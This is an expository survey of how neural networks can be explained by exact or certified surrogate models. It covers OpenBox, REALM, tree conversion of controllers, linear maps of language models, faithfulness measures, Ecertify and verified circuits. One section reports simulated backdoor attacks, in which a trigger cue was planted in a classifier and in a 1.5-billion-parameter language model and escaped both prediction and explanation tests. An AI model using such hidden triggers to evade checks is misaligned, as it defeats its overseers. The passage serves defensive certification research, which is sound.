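To describe a network on a whole data set, OpenBox goes through the training inputs and stores a new formula and polytope whenever an input produces a new pattern. Chu and colleagues tried this on two networks that classified small grey images of clothing, one distinguishing ankle boots from bags and the other coats from pullovers. Each had 784 inputs and 10 hidden units, so there were 1,024 conceivable patterns, but OpenBox found only 78 in the first network and 23 in the second. In a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, it found 266 out of about 4.2 million.

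Most of the patterns in the two-input network are geometrically impossible. If all 22 units were in one layer, their boundaries would be straight lines, and 22 lines can cut a plane into at most 254 pieces. This network had three hidden layers, and the boundaries of later units bend wherever an earlier unit switches, which is why the count could exceed 254.

On 600 test images from each clothing task, OpenBox gave exactly the network's probabilities. LIME's predictions differed greatly from the network's for coats and pullovers and sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's exact match follows from the algebra, so it shows only that the software works. About half the images had the same coefficients as their nearest neighbour, which is more informative because it shows that the formulas applied to more than isolated inputs.

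The pieces can be very large. Chu and colleagues also trained networks whose weights they pushed to be non-negative and mostly zero. In the one for coats and pullovers, a single polytope contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. Applied to all 8,000, the formula would get about 88% right even if it failed on every image outside the polytope. A logistic regression trained directly on the images got 84.7%. These figures suggest that most of the network's advantage came from finding a better linear formula, and very little from dividing up the images. Chu and colleagues instead interpret the result as "divide and conquer", in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear formula can separate the rest. An approximate surrogate would have made the source of the advantage harder to establish, because its own errors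 could have accounted for a difference of a few percentage points.

### Why the pieces shrink

Ten hidden units are very few. Each additional unit doubles the number of conceivable patterns, and although geometry rules out many, there can still be far too many left to list. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) cites an upper bound of order n^(pL) on their number, where n is the width of the widest hidden layer, p the number of inputs and L the number of hidden layers. The bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs and with depth.

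One of their networks predicts Californian house prices from 8 inputs, with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. It has 2³²⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 10⁹⁶. The upper bound is of order 256¹⁶, or about 10³⁸, while the training set has 13,209 examples. The trained network may use fewer patterns than this bound allows, but Cheng and colleagues warn that patterns can be nearly unique to each input, with many polytopes that are tiny or contain a single data point. In that case, an exact surrogate for one house would have perfect fidelity but near-zero coverage, because it would apply to almost no other house.

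### Merging the pieces

REALM (Regime-Switching, Explainable, and Activation-Induced Linear Models) gives up exactness in order to cover more inputs with each formula. It has three stages.

1. Train a "student" network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network. A single layer produces far fewer patterns.
2. Group similar activation patterns of the student into a chosen number of clusters, called regimes.
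3. Fit one linear formula per regime. The final prediction is an average of the formulas, weighted by how well the input's pattern matches each regime. On tabular data nearly all the weight usually falls on one regime.

A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, predicts each input's regime from its features so that people can see why the input belongs there.

The two-unit network shows why merging neighbouring patterns may add little error. Its formulas on either side of the boundary x₁ = 1, x₂ + 1 and x₁ + x₂, differ by x₁ − 1, which is zero on the boundary and small near it. More generally, in a network with one hidden layer, switching one unit changes the formula by a multiple of that unit's weighted sum. One formula can therefore approximate the network well on two neighbouring polytopes if most of the inputs lie near their shared boundary. The error grows as inputs lie further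 from the boundary or as the merged patterns differ in more units.

Each stage loses some exactness. The student only imitates the original network, merged polytopes no longer have a single correct formula, and the gate only approximates the assignment to regimes. Stage 3 also departs from the usual surrogate objective, because REALM fits its formulas mainly to the true labels. It uses the original network's outputs as labels only for the synthetic examples it adds to regimes with little data.

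Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on the true labels rather than fidelity. The table gives averages over five runs on three data sets. For hourly bicycle rentals and house prices, it shows root mean squared error, where lower is better. For forest cover types, it shows the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks the correct class above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

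| Data set | Regimes | Original network | Student | REALM | Single linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 50 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 | 203.5 |
| House prices | 150 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| Forest cover | 30 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

REALM predicts better than a single linear model on all three, but worse than the network, and nearly all the loss comes after the student stage. The figures also limit how closely REALM can match the network. Root mean squared error behaves like a distance, so if REALM's error against the true rentals is 142.3 and the network's is 89.5, the root mean squared difference between their predictions must be at least 52.8 and could be as much as 231.8. Similarly, the student's error of 90.4 does not prove that it imitates the network closely.

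More regimes did not always help. On bicycle rentals, the error was lowest (134.7) with 10 regimes, probably because each formula then had more data. The surrogates are also not especially easy to read. In the largest regime for bicycle rentals, the formulas used about 17 of the 19 features. House prices needed 150 regimes, which the gate could identify only moderately well (area under the curve 0.738). For images, the formulas are linear in features the student learned rather than in pixels, so a reader must interpret those features too.

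### Trees equivalent to a controller

Instead of merging the pieces, one can keep them all and organise them in a decision tree. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does this for controllers, which are networks that repeatedly choose an action from measurements such as position and speed. The network scores each action and picks the one with the highest score.

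The algorithm starts at the root of the tree, with all possible inputs. At each node it applies one of three rules.

1. If some hidden unit can be either on or off for the inputs that reach this node, split them according to that unit's state.
2. If every unit's state is settled but different actions can still have the highest score, split according to which of two scores is higher.
3. If only one action can win, make the node a leaf with that action.

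The algorithm determines which rule applies by using linear programming, a standard method for checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. This prevents it from creating branches that no input can reach.

In Chang and colleagues' example, a network with one hidden unit gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁). The root of the tree tests whether x₁ is positive. If it isn't, action 1 wins. If it is, a second test compares x₁ with 0.001, and action 3 wins if x₁ is larger, while action 1 wins otherwise. This three-leaf tree always chooses the same action as the network, but the single test x₁ > 0.001 would be enough.

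Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every possible input. This is a much larger region than one polytope, although the tree reproduces only the choice of action and not the scores. The cost is the size of the tree. For n inputs and m actions, the number of nodes is at most a constant times

2^m · ∏ (wᵏ)ⁿ / n!,

where wᵏ is the width of hidden layer k and the product runs over the hidden layers. This is polynomial in the width, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling both widths multiplies the bound by 16 if there are 2 inputs and by 256 if there are 4. For an image with 784 pixels, the bound is astronomically large.

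The experiments therefore used very small problems. In MountainCar, which has two input measurements, an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill, and in CartPole, which has four, a cart must balance a pole. All the conversions took less than a minute. Chang and colleagues then used automatic solvers to check safety and performance properties, such as whether the car would reach the top from every starting point in an interval. With one method, checking the trees was up to 21 times faster than checking the networks for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole. Another method could check a three-leaf tree for up to 64 time steps within 60,000 seconds, compared with 38 for the equivalent network.

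These trees are more useful to a solver than to a person. They are hard to read because every test can involve a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the regions become more intricate as the network gets deeper. But because the tree matches the network exactly, anything the solver proves about the tree's actions is also true of the network's. With an approximate tree, the proof might not hold for the network. An engineer can therefore verify the tree and run the network, which chooses actions faster than the tree when it has many layers.

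### Linear maps for language models

Large language models are not piecewise linear. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. From these embeddings, they compute an output embedding that determines the probabilities of the next token. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) showed that for any one text, this computation can still be written as a linear map.

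Golden's method for forming the linear map relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in these models has the form A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input. There are three kinds of nonlinear step. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread. A gated activation multiplies a number by a smooth switch, as in Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1. Attention mixes information from different tokens using weights that depend on the tokens.

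1. Run the model on the text and record the divisors, the gates and the attention weights.
2. Treat these values as constants, so that all the remaining operations are linear.
3. Differentiate the output embedding with respect to each input embedding. This gives one matrix per token, and together these matrices make up the "detached Jacobian". A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and "detached" refers to the software command that keeps the recorded values constant.

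Multiplying each token's matrix by its embedding and adding the results gives the model's output embedding:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ.

There is no constant term because the models have none in their linear layers.

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Golden tested this on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". The relative error was about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. In the later version, which used 64-bit numbers, it was below 10⁻¹³. An error that shrinks this much with more precise arithmetic is almost certainly rounding error, so the match is exact for practical purposes.

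However, the map is exact for one input only. For a ReLU unit, A(x) is 1 for every positive input and 0 for every negative one, so the recorded value stays correct until the unit switches. But for Swish, A(x) is the sigmoid of x, which changes continuously. At x = 2 it is about 0.88, which gives the linear map 0.88x and the correct output, 1.76. At x = 1 the same map gives 0.88, but the true output is 0.73. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear for this reason and notes that the matrices can be extremely different for nearby inputs.

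The map does not even show how the output responds to a very small change in the input. At x = 2, the map multiplies x by 0.88, but the slope of Swish is about 1.09 because a change in x also changes the sigmoid. The ordinary Jacobian includes this effect, so it describes small changes correctly, but multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of the actual output, 1.76. In Golden's tests on whole models, the ordinary Jacobian also failed to reproduce the output.

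Golden replies that validity in a neighbourhood matters less for language models, because only certain embeddings correspond to real tokens. No real input contains a word halfway between "bridge" and "tunnel", but people do want to know what would happen if "tunnel" replaced "bridge", and this requires a new set of matrices for the whole text.

An exact match at one input is also weak evidence about how the model works. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, and anyone can write it down without knowing anything about the model. The detached Jacobian is more interesting because it comes from the model's own weights, gates and attention. Golden gives some evidence that it contains meaningful information. He took the matrices from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B for the text "The Golden Gate" and applied them to "Here is a painting of the", and the model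 continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices contain information that transfers between texts, but the paper presents only three such examples, as pilot results, and the proof of exactness doesn't cover this use.

The map is also hard to read, even though it is linear. In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries, and a text of eight tokens needs about 75 million. Golden looks for structure by finding each matrix's strongest directions and the tokens closest to them. This makes the matrices easier to interpret, but a summary based on only a few directions is again an approximation.

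### What exactness buys in a small region

For a ReLU network, an exact formula has no fitting error and does not depend on a choice of neighbourhood width or a random sample, so two analysts with the same weights will get the same coefficients and boundaries. An exact formula is valuable for studying one decision and very small changes to it, or when a solver can combine all the pieces into a proof. A pointwise map provides less because it reproduces the network's output at a single input, not across a region around it.

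A small exact region can also be misleading about which inputs matter. At (1.01, 0), both units of the example network are on, and the exact formula is x₂ + 1. This formula ignores x₁, but it holds only within 0.01 of that point. If x₁ falls by 0.5, the network's output drops from 1 to 0.51, while the formula still gives 1.

We could instead fit one linear formula to all inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, weighting them equally. The best fit is 0.375 + 0.5x₁ + x₂. It understates the effect of x₁ below 1 and overstates it above 1, and it matches the network only where x₁ is 0.75 or 1.25, but its R-squared over this region is 0.89, compared with 0.11 for x₂ + 1. Someone who expects x₁ to vary by half a unit would do better with the approximate formula, provided they know how large its errors can be.

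## What can be guaranteed about a surrogate that is only approximate?

Guarantees about a surrogate's error come in three strengths. The formula 0.375 + 0.5x₁ + x₂ can illustrate all three. It approximates the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 1) where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ is between −0.25 and 0.25.

- **An average over a distribution.** If all these inputs are equally likely, the root mean squared error is about 0.07.
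- **A high-probability claim about the worst case.** An analyst could query the network at 1,000 random inputs and record the largest error. It would almost certainly be between 0.124 and 0.125, since the chance that all 1,000 errors fall below 0.124 is about 1 in 3,000.
- **A proof for every input.** In this region x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so the first unit is always on. The error then depends only on x₁, and a little algebra shows that it never exceeds 0.125.

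Vidal and Ferry contrast surrogates that must equal the model throughout a domain with those that analysts test on a finite set of points, and note some intermediate options. For real networks, the stronger guarantees need many more queries or access to the weights.

### Averages and the number of samples they need

A fixed surrogate's average agreement with the network is easy to bound. Suppose the surrogate matches the network's label on 950 of 1,000 fresh inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of agreement is within 4.3 percentage points of 95%. This holds for a network of any size, provided the inputs come from the distribution of interest and the analyst did not use them to fit the surrogate.

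A method like LIME produces a new explanation for each input, so there is no single surrogate to test. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that can be used instead. Consistency is the probability that an input gets the same label from the network as another input with the same explanation. Sufficiency is the probability that an input gets the same label as another input to which its explanation also applies, even if the method gave that other input a different explanation.

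For example, suppose a network labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency compares this image with others that have the same explanation. Sufficiency compares it with every image that contains a zebra, including those explained by "contains a baobab tree". Measuring sufficiency therefore requires knowing which inputs an explanation applies to. This is clear for a rule but not for a LIME formula, so Dasgupta and colleagues assess only LIME's consistency.

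For a decision tree, the explanation is the path to a leaf, and the two measures coincide. They are related to fidelity but not equal to it. If the network gives the label A to 90% of the inputs in a leaf, a tree that predicts A there has 90% fidelity on that leaf, but two random inputs from the leaf share a label with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The measures also don't depend on the tree's own predictions, so a tree with the wrong label on every leaf would get the same score as one with the same leaves and the right labels. Simplicity doesn't affect the score either, and an explanation that highlights every word of a text scores a perfect 1 by definition.

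To estimate either measure from n samples, Dasgupta and colleagues take each sample in turn, find the other samples to which its explanation applies, and calculate the share that have its label. They then average these shares. A sample with no such companions counts as zero. They prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π)) )²,

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share to which it applies. (For consistency, the two are equal.) The first term is ordinary sampling noise, and the second is a bias due to rare explanations.

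If all explanations are equally common, 1,000 samples guarantee a root mean squared error of at most 0.06 when there are 100 explanations. With 2,048 explanations, the bound rises to 0.62, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. If some explanations are much rarer than others, a cautious rule is to take k · (12/ε) · log(3/ε) samples, where k is the number of distinct explanations and ε is the tolerable mean squared error.

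Dasgupta and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment on census records. They used a tree with 2,048 leaves as both the model and its own explanation, so the true consistency was 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. This is close to the 0.88 that the theory predicts for that many samples if all leaves are equally common.

If every input has its own explanation, no number of samples is enough to estimate consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although the consistency of one is 1 and that of the other is 0.5. This problem arises in practice with LIME, because its coefficients are real numbers that rarely repeat exactly. One remedy is rounding, which Dasgupta and colleagues tried on SHAP, a method that divides the difference between the output and a fixed baseline among the features. Inputs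 with identical SHAP explanations must have identical outputs, so SHAP's true consistency is 1. On the census data, the estimate was 0.02 without rounding and 0.95 with rounding to one digit. On a chess data set, it stayed at 0 even with rounding. Rounding also changes the explanation, so a good score for the rounded version doesn't necessarily apply to the original.

Both measures depend on the distribution of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners and compared four methods on each. Anchors, a rule-based method, was the most consistent in one population (0.93), and SHAP in the other (0.89). An average guarantee must therefore be re-established whenever the population changes.

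### Conformal certificates for explanations

Conformal prediction uses a surrogate's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose an analyst measures the surrogate's error on 99 fresh inputs. With probability at least 90%, the error on the next input will be no larger than the 90th smallest of those errors. The only assumption is that the 100 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, so the large errors could still be concentrated in one group, such as patients over 80.

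*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes using this technique to certify explanations separately from predictions. The explanation certificate would set a lower limit on faithfulness and an upper limit on how much the explanation changes between neighbouring inputs. One way to measure faithfulness is to delete the features the explanation ranks highest and check how the output changes. If either limit or the prediction certificate fails, the system should abstain or defer to a person.

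The argument for a separate certificate compares two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input feature, which is always zero in the data used for certification. The first model gives it no weight and the second gives it a large weight. Their outputs match on all the certification data, so no test of accuracy, calibration or confidence on that data can distinguish them. If the feature becomes active later, the second model can fail badly. In a simulation, its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41. Measuring fidelity on the certification data can't distinguish the models either, because a surrogate fitted to that data matches both equally well.

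Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's internals. This follows only if the tester is limited to the certification data. A tester who can choose the queries can set the feature to 1 and see the outputs diverge. But if the feature is a secret trigger phrase, the tester may have no realistic chance of finding the right query.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the proposed certificate. Most of them compare a quantity called S with a fixed limit of 0.20 instead of using the conformal limits. S is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the model's current feature weights and a set of reference weights, so it measures whether the model has changed, not whether an explanation is true of it.

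Shakhovska and colleagues simulated an attack on a classifier that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They planted a rare cue in the training messages so that the classifier would later rate any message containing it as popular. As they planted the cue in more messages, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Validation accuracy was misleading because it improved from 0.73 to 0.89. S moved in the right direction, rising from 0.10 to 0.18, but it never crossed the limit, so the certificate would have stayed valid throughout.

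Shakhovska and colleagues also attacked a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the success rate reached 99%. Neither the prediction tests nor the explanation tests revealed the attack, because both used texts that did not contain the trigger.

### Searching for the worst case with queries

Guarantees about averages cannot rule out a serious failure on a rare input. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar et al., 2024) therefore examines how far one can move from an explained input in any direction before the explanation becomes inaccurate. Its method, Ecertify, needs only queries to the network and works with any explanation that can be applied to other inputs.

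Ecertify measures the fidelity at a single input x as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, where f is the network and g is the surrogate. The user sets a threshold θ, such as 0.75. Ecertify then searches for the largest w for which fidelity is at least θ at every input whose features each differ from the explained input's by at most w. These inputs form a hypercube of half-width w centered on the explained input. The search has four steps.

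1. Choose a starting half-width and query the network at random inputs in the cube.
2. If the fidelity is high enough at all of them, double the half-width.
3. If it is too low at any of them, try a half-width midway between the largest that has passed and the smallest that has failed. Once a cube has failed, use midpoints after passes too.
4. Stop after a set number of tests (ten in the experiments) and return the largest half-width that passed.

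Each test queries only the part of the cube that lies outside the last one to pass.

For example, the surrogate g(x) = x can explain a network that computes |x| at the input 0.5. The surrogate is exact for positive inputs and has an error of 2|x| for negative ones. With θ = 0.75, it fails below −0.125, so the largest valid interval centered at 0.5 has a half-width of 0.625. The search first tries a half-width of 0.2 and accepts it, then accepts 0.4, rejects 0.8, accepts 0.6, rejects 0.7 and 0.65, and accepts 0.625, provided the random queries find a failure whenever one exists.

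Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three ways of choosing the queries.

- The uniform strategy spreads all Q queries evenly at random over the region.
- The uniform incremental strategy works in rounds. It picks a few random centres and queries several points close to each. In later rounds it uses more centres, with fewer points around each.
- The adaptive incremental strategy also starts each round from random centres, but it then repeatedly drops the half with the best fidelity nearby and concentrates its queries on the rest.

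For the uniform strategy, the probability of missing a failure is simple to calculate. Let F be the share of the region where the fidelity is too low. One query misses these inputs with probability 1 − F, so all Q miss them with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−QF). The probability of finding the failure is therefore at least

1 − exp(−QF).

The bounds for the other two strategies have the same form, with F measured around the best-placed centre. If the surrogate fails on 0.5% of the region, 1,000 queries drawn uniformly from it have a 0.7% chance of missing the failure.

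But F can be extremely small when there are many features. Suppose the surrogate fails only when each of 20 features is in the upper half of its range. Then F is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the bound allows a 99.9% chance that 1,000 queries miss the failure. Reducing this to 5% would take about 3.1 million queries.

F is also unknown in practice. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have already sampled, so the estimate misses any small pocket of failures that no query has reached. They also give a formula that doesn't need F and instead uses the gap between the two lowest fidelities found. This formula holds only in the limit of infinitely many queries, and its guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. If the gap is 0.001, the formula gives a 91% chance with 2 features, but only 39% with 20, that the true minimum is within 0.01 of the lowest fidelity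 found.

It is safer to bound how often the surrogate fails than to bound its largest error. If 1,000 queries drawn uniformly at random from the region all pass, we can be 95% confident that the surrogate fails on at most 0.3% of the region. This holds for any number of features, but it doesn't limit how bad the failures are.

An analyst who knows how fast the network's output can change can make a stronger claim. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a linear surrogate with coefficient vector a is exact at the explained input. The error then grows by at most L + ‖a‖ per unit of distance, so the fidelity is guaranteed, without any queries, to be at least θ within a distance of (1 − θ)/(L + ‖a‖). For |x| and g(x) = x, this distance is 0.25/2 = 0.125, a fifth of the correct half-width. Ecertify can start from this region and search outwards. But a finite set of queries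 cannot establish L, so the analyst must get it from another source.

### How well Ecertify performed

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tested Ecertify on an artificial function for which the correct half-width is 1 divided by the number of features. With 10 features, the correct half-width is 0.1. Using 10,000 queries per test, two of the three strategies averaged 0.100, but the uniform incremental strategy averaged 0.117, so at least some of the cubes it certified contained failures. With 10,000 features, all three strategies came within 11% of the correct answer. They took between 5 and 113 seconds, compared with 73 minutes for a general-purpose optimiser.

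The result for 10,000 features is suspiciously good. The slopes and the correct half-width imply that the function is the sum of the inputs near the origin and that the surrogate is 0.75 times this sum, so the surrogate fails where the sum is above 1 or below −1. In a cube twice the correct size, positive and negative inputs almost always cancel. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 0.012, and no realistic number of uniform queries would find a point where it reaches 1 or −1. The search therefore probably stopped near the right answer because of some other detail, such as the starting half-width, and not because uniform sampling found failures. The test is poor evidence that Ecertify can find failures when there are thousands of features.

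On real data there was no correct answer to compare against, but the three strategies and the optimiser usually found similar half-widths for explanations of image classifiers and of tree-based models for credit and heart records. LIME's explanations generally stayed valid over larger cubes than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the explained input but quickly loses accuracy away from it, while LIME's formula may be slightly wrong at that input but more accurate further away. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the explained input, so it had no valid cube.

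A certified explanation can be reused for several inputs, which on the credit data saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would otherwise have needed. Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as covered if the 60% of the applicant's features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the cube, so some explanations may have been reused outside the certified region. The measured fidelity was still above the threshold for most of these applicants, but this is an observation about averages and does not follow from the certificate.

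### How a verifier proves a bound

A verifier is a program that uses a network's weights to bound its outputs over a continuous set of inputs. The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. In the two-unit example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.25 and 1.75, and x₁ − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The first unit's output is therefore between 0.25 and 1.75, the second's is between 0 and 0.5, and the network's is between −0.25 and 1.75. The surrogate's output is between 0.375 and 1.375, so its error is at most 1.625.

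This bound is valid but 13 times too large, because the calculation treats the network and the surrogate as if they could receive different inputs. Better verifiers keep track of how each unit's output depends on the inputs, using linear bounds. Where the result is still too loose, they split the problem into cases. Here there are two:

- If x₁ ≤ 1, the second unit is off and the network minus the surrogate is 0.5x₁ − 0.375.
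- If x₁ > 1, the second unit is on and the difference is 0.625 − 0.5x₁.

Both expressions stay between −0.125 and 0.125, which proves the bound for every input in the region. But each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all instances efficiently. Verifiers therefore usually have a time limit and sometimes return no answer.

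### Input-robust circuits

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to certify a surrogate that is part of the network itself. They keep some of the network's components, which form a circuit, and fix the outputs of the others at a constant, usually zero. In their image networks, a component is a single neuron or a filter, which responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

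Let f be the network and f_C the circuit. The circuit is input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a distance ε of at least one of a chosen set of reference inputs. In the experiments, this distance is the largest change to any pixel, and for classifiers the comparison uses only the score of the correct class. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single input and produces both outputs. The verifier then bounds the difference. The same approach can work for other surrogates that can be written as networks, including linear formulas.

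The circuit search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, beginning with the later layers. It accepts a removal only if the verifier proves that the condition still holds. A comparison run used the same procedure but checked only the reference inputs, usually three images of the same class. The verifier then tested how many of the resulting circuits were input-robust.

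| Images | Components | Size, points only | Input-robust | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

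The verified circuits are all input-robust by construction, so two other results are more informative: most circuits checked only at single points fail under tiny changes to the image, and making them robust takes only a few more components. The comparison doesn't show how well a good sampling method would do, because the faster procedure was not run on any altered images. It took less than a third of a second on average, so there was plenty of time to test many.

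The condition is also fairly lenient. A certified circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the network's by up to 2 for digits and objects and by up to 5 for traffic signs. Its scores for the other classes can differ by any amount, so it may choose a different class than the network does. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the circuit to keep at least half of the network's lead for the winning class over the runner-up. With this condition, 73% of the circuits checked only at single points were robust, but the verified circuits were larger, averaging 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2.

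The removed components might never all be zero in the working network, so fixing them at zero is questionable. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. It requires the circuit's output on the reference inputs to stay within δ of the network's output when the removed components are set to any values they would take for some input in a region. Depending on the data set, 38% to 58% of the circuits found by setting removed components to zero passed this test, as did 33% to 63% of those found by setting them to average values. Finding a circuit that was certain to pass took 3 to 90 minutes.

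### When a circuit is as small as possible

A certified circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x on the interval [0, 1] with three separate units. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three. But removing both ReLUs together leaves the output unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality. The weakest requires that at least one component is indispensable. The second requires that no single component can be removed, as in the three-unit example. The third requires that no group of components can be removed, and the strictest requires that no smaller valid circuit exists anywhere in the network. They prove that the one-at-a-time search reaches the third level if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. For the strictest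 level, they look for small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network, then find the smallest circuit that includes at least one member of every such set.

They show that adding components is always safe if the circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and any activations that occur separately can also occur together. The last condition is hard to meet. Even the two-unit network for |x| violates it on [−1, 1], because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can each equal 1, but never for the same input.

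### The price of a larger region

The regions in these proofs are small, and widening them makes the circuits less useful as simplifications. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to change by 0.005, the verified circuits kept 14.5 of the 34 neurons on average. When they allowed changes of 0.05, the circuits kept 28.8 and took about 28 minutes to find. None of the circuits checked only at single points were robust over this larger region. The guarantee still covered only inputs close to the three reference images.

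The networks were also small, and the one for digits has 10,479 parameters. According to Hadad and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, which most language models use, remain a major challenge. Anyone fitting a surrogate to a large language model today will usually have to rely on averages or sampling.

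## Do feature-importance scores say anything that a surrogate does not?

Many explanations of a network's output consist only of feature-importance scores, which give one number per input feature to indicate how much it contributed. Six kinds are common.

- The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature, measured at the explained input.
- Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value.
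- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the explained input. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.
- Occlusion replaces a feature with its baseline value and records the drop in the output.
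- KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. Suppose the features start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when it switches, averaged over every possible order.

The four scores that use gradients require access to the network's internals, while occlusion and KernelSHAP need only queries.

None of these definitions involves a surrogate, but the scores can still match a surrogate's coefficients. For the film review "delightfully grim", the network's output is 0.9. Removing "delightfully" lowers it to 0.3 and removing "grim" lowers it to 0.8, so occlusion gives the words scores of 0.6 and 0.1. These are almost exactly LIME's coefficients at its default width. The Shapley value of "delightfully" is 0.4, the average of the 0.2 it adds to the output without "grim" (from 0.6 to 0.8) and the 0.6 it adds with "grim".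 The Shapley value of "grim" is −0.1, because the word lowers the output by 0.3 without "delightfully" and raises it by 0.1 with "delightfully". LIME's coefficients equal these Shapley values when all four versions of the text count equally, although for longer texts the two can differ. Occlusion and KernelSHAP disagree about "grim", and LIME's coefficient for it changes sign with the width, because the word's effect depends on whether "delightfully" is present.

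### Eight methods, one kind of surrogate

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that the six scores above all fit a linear surrogate, as do LIME and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of removing parts of it. All eight methods minimise an expected loss over perturbed versions of the explained input, which is the general fitting objective without the penalty for size. They differ only in how they perturb the input and in what the loss compares.

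| Method | Perturbation | What the surrogate must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds Gaussian noise of almost zero width | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | multiplies the input by a number just below 1 | slopes |
| LIME | sets random features to zero, favouring versions close to the original | outputs |
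| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, favouring versions that keep very few or nearly all features | outputs |
| Occlusion | sets one feature to zero | drop in the output |

Four of the methods match slopes, using what Han and colleagues call the gradient-matching loss. For a random noise vector ξ added to the explained input x₀, this is

E ‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖².

Here ∇f is the network's gradient and w is the surrogate's vector of coefficients, which is also the surrogate's gradient at every input. The mean of a collection of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the best w is the network's average gradient under noise, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks, this average approaches the gradient at x₀.

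If the perturbation multiplies the input by α instead, the slope to match for feature i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at αx₀. Averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and keeping α close to 1 gives gradient times input. A loss that matches slopes cannot determine the surrogate's intercept, because adding a constant leaves the slopes unchanged.

Occlusion fits the scheme least naturally, because it makes one perturbation per feature and the surrogate has one coefficient per feature. The fit is therefore always perfect, and calling occlusion a surrogate adds little.

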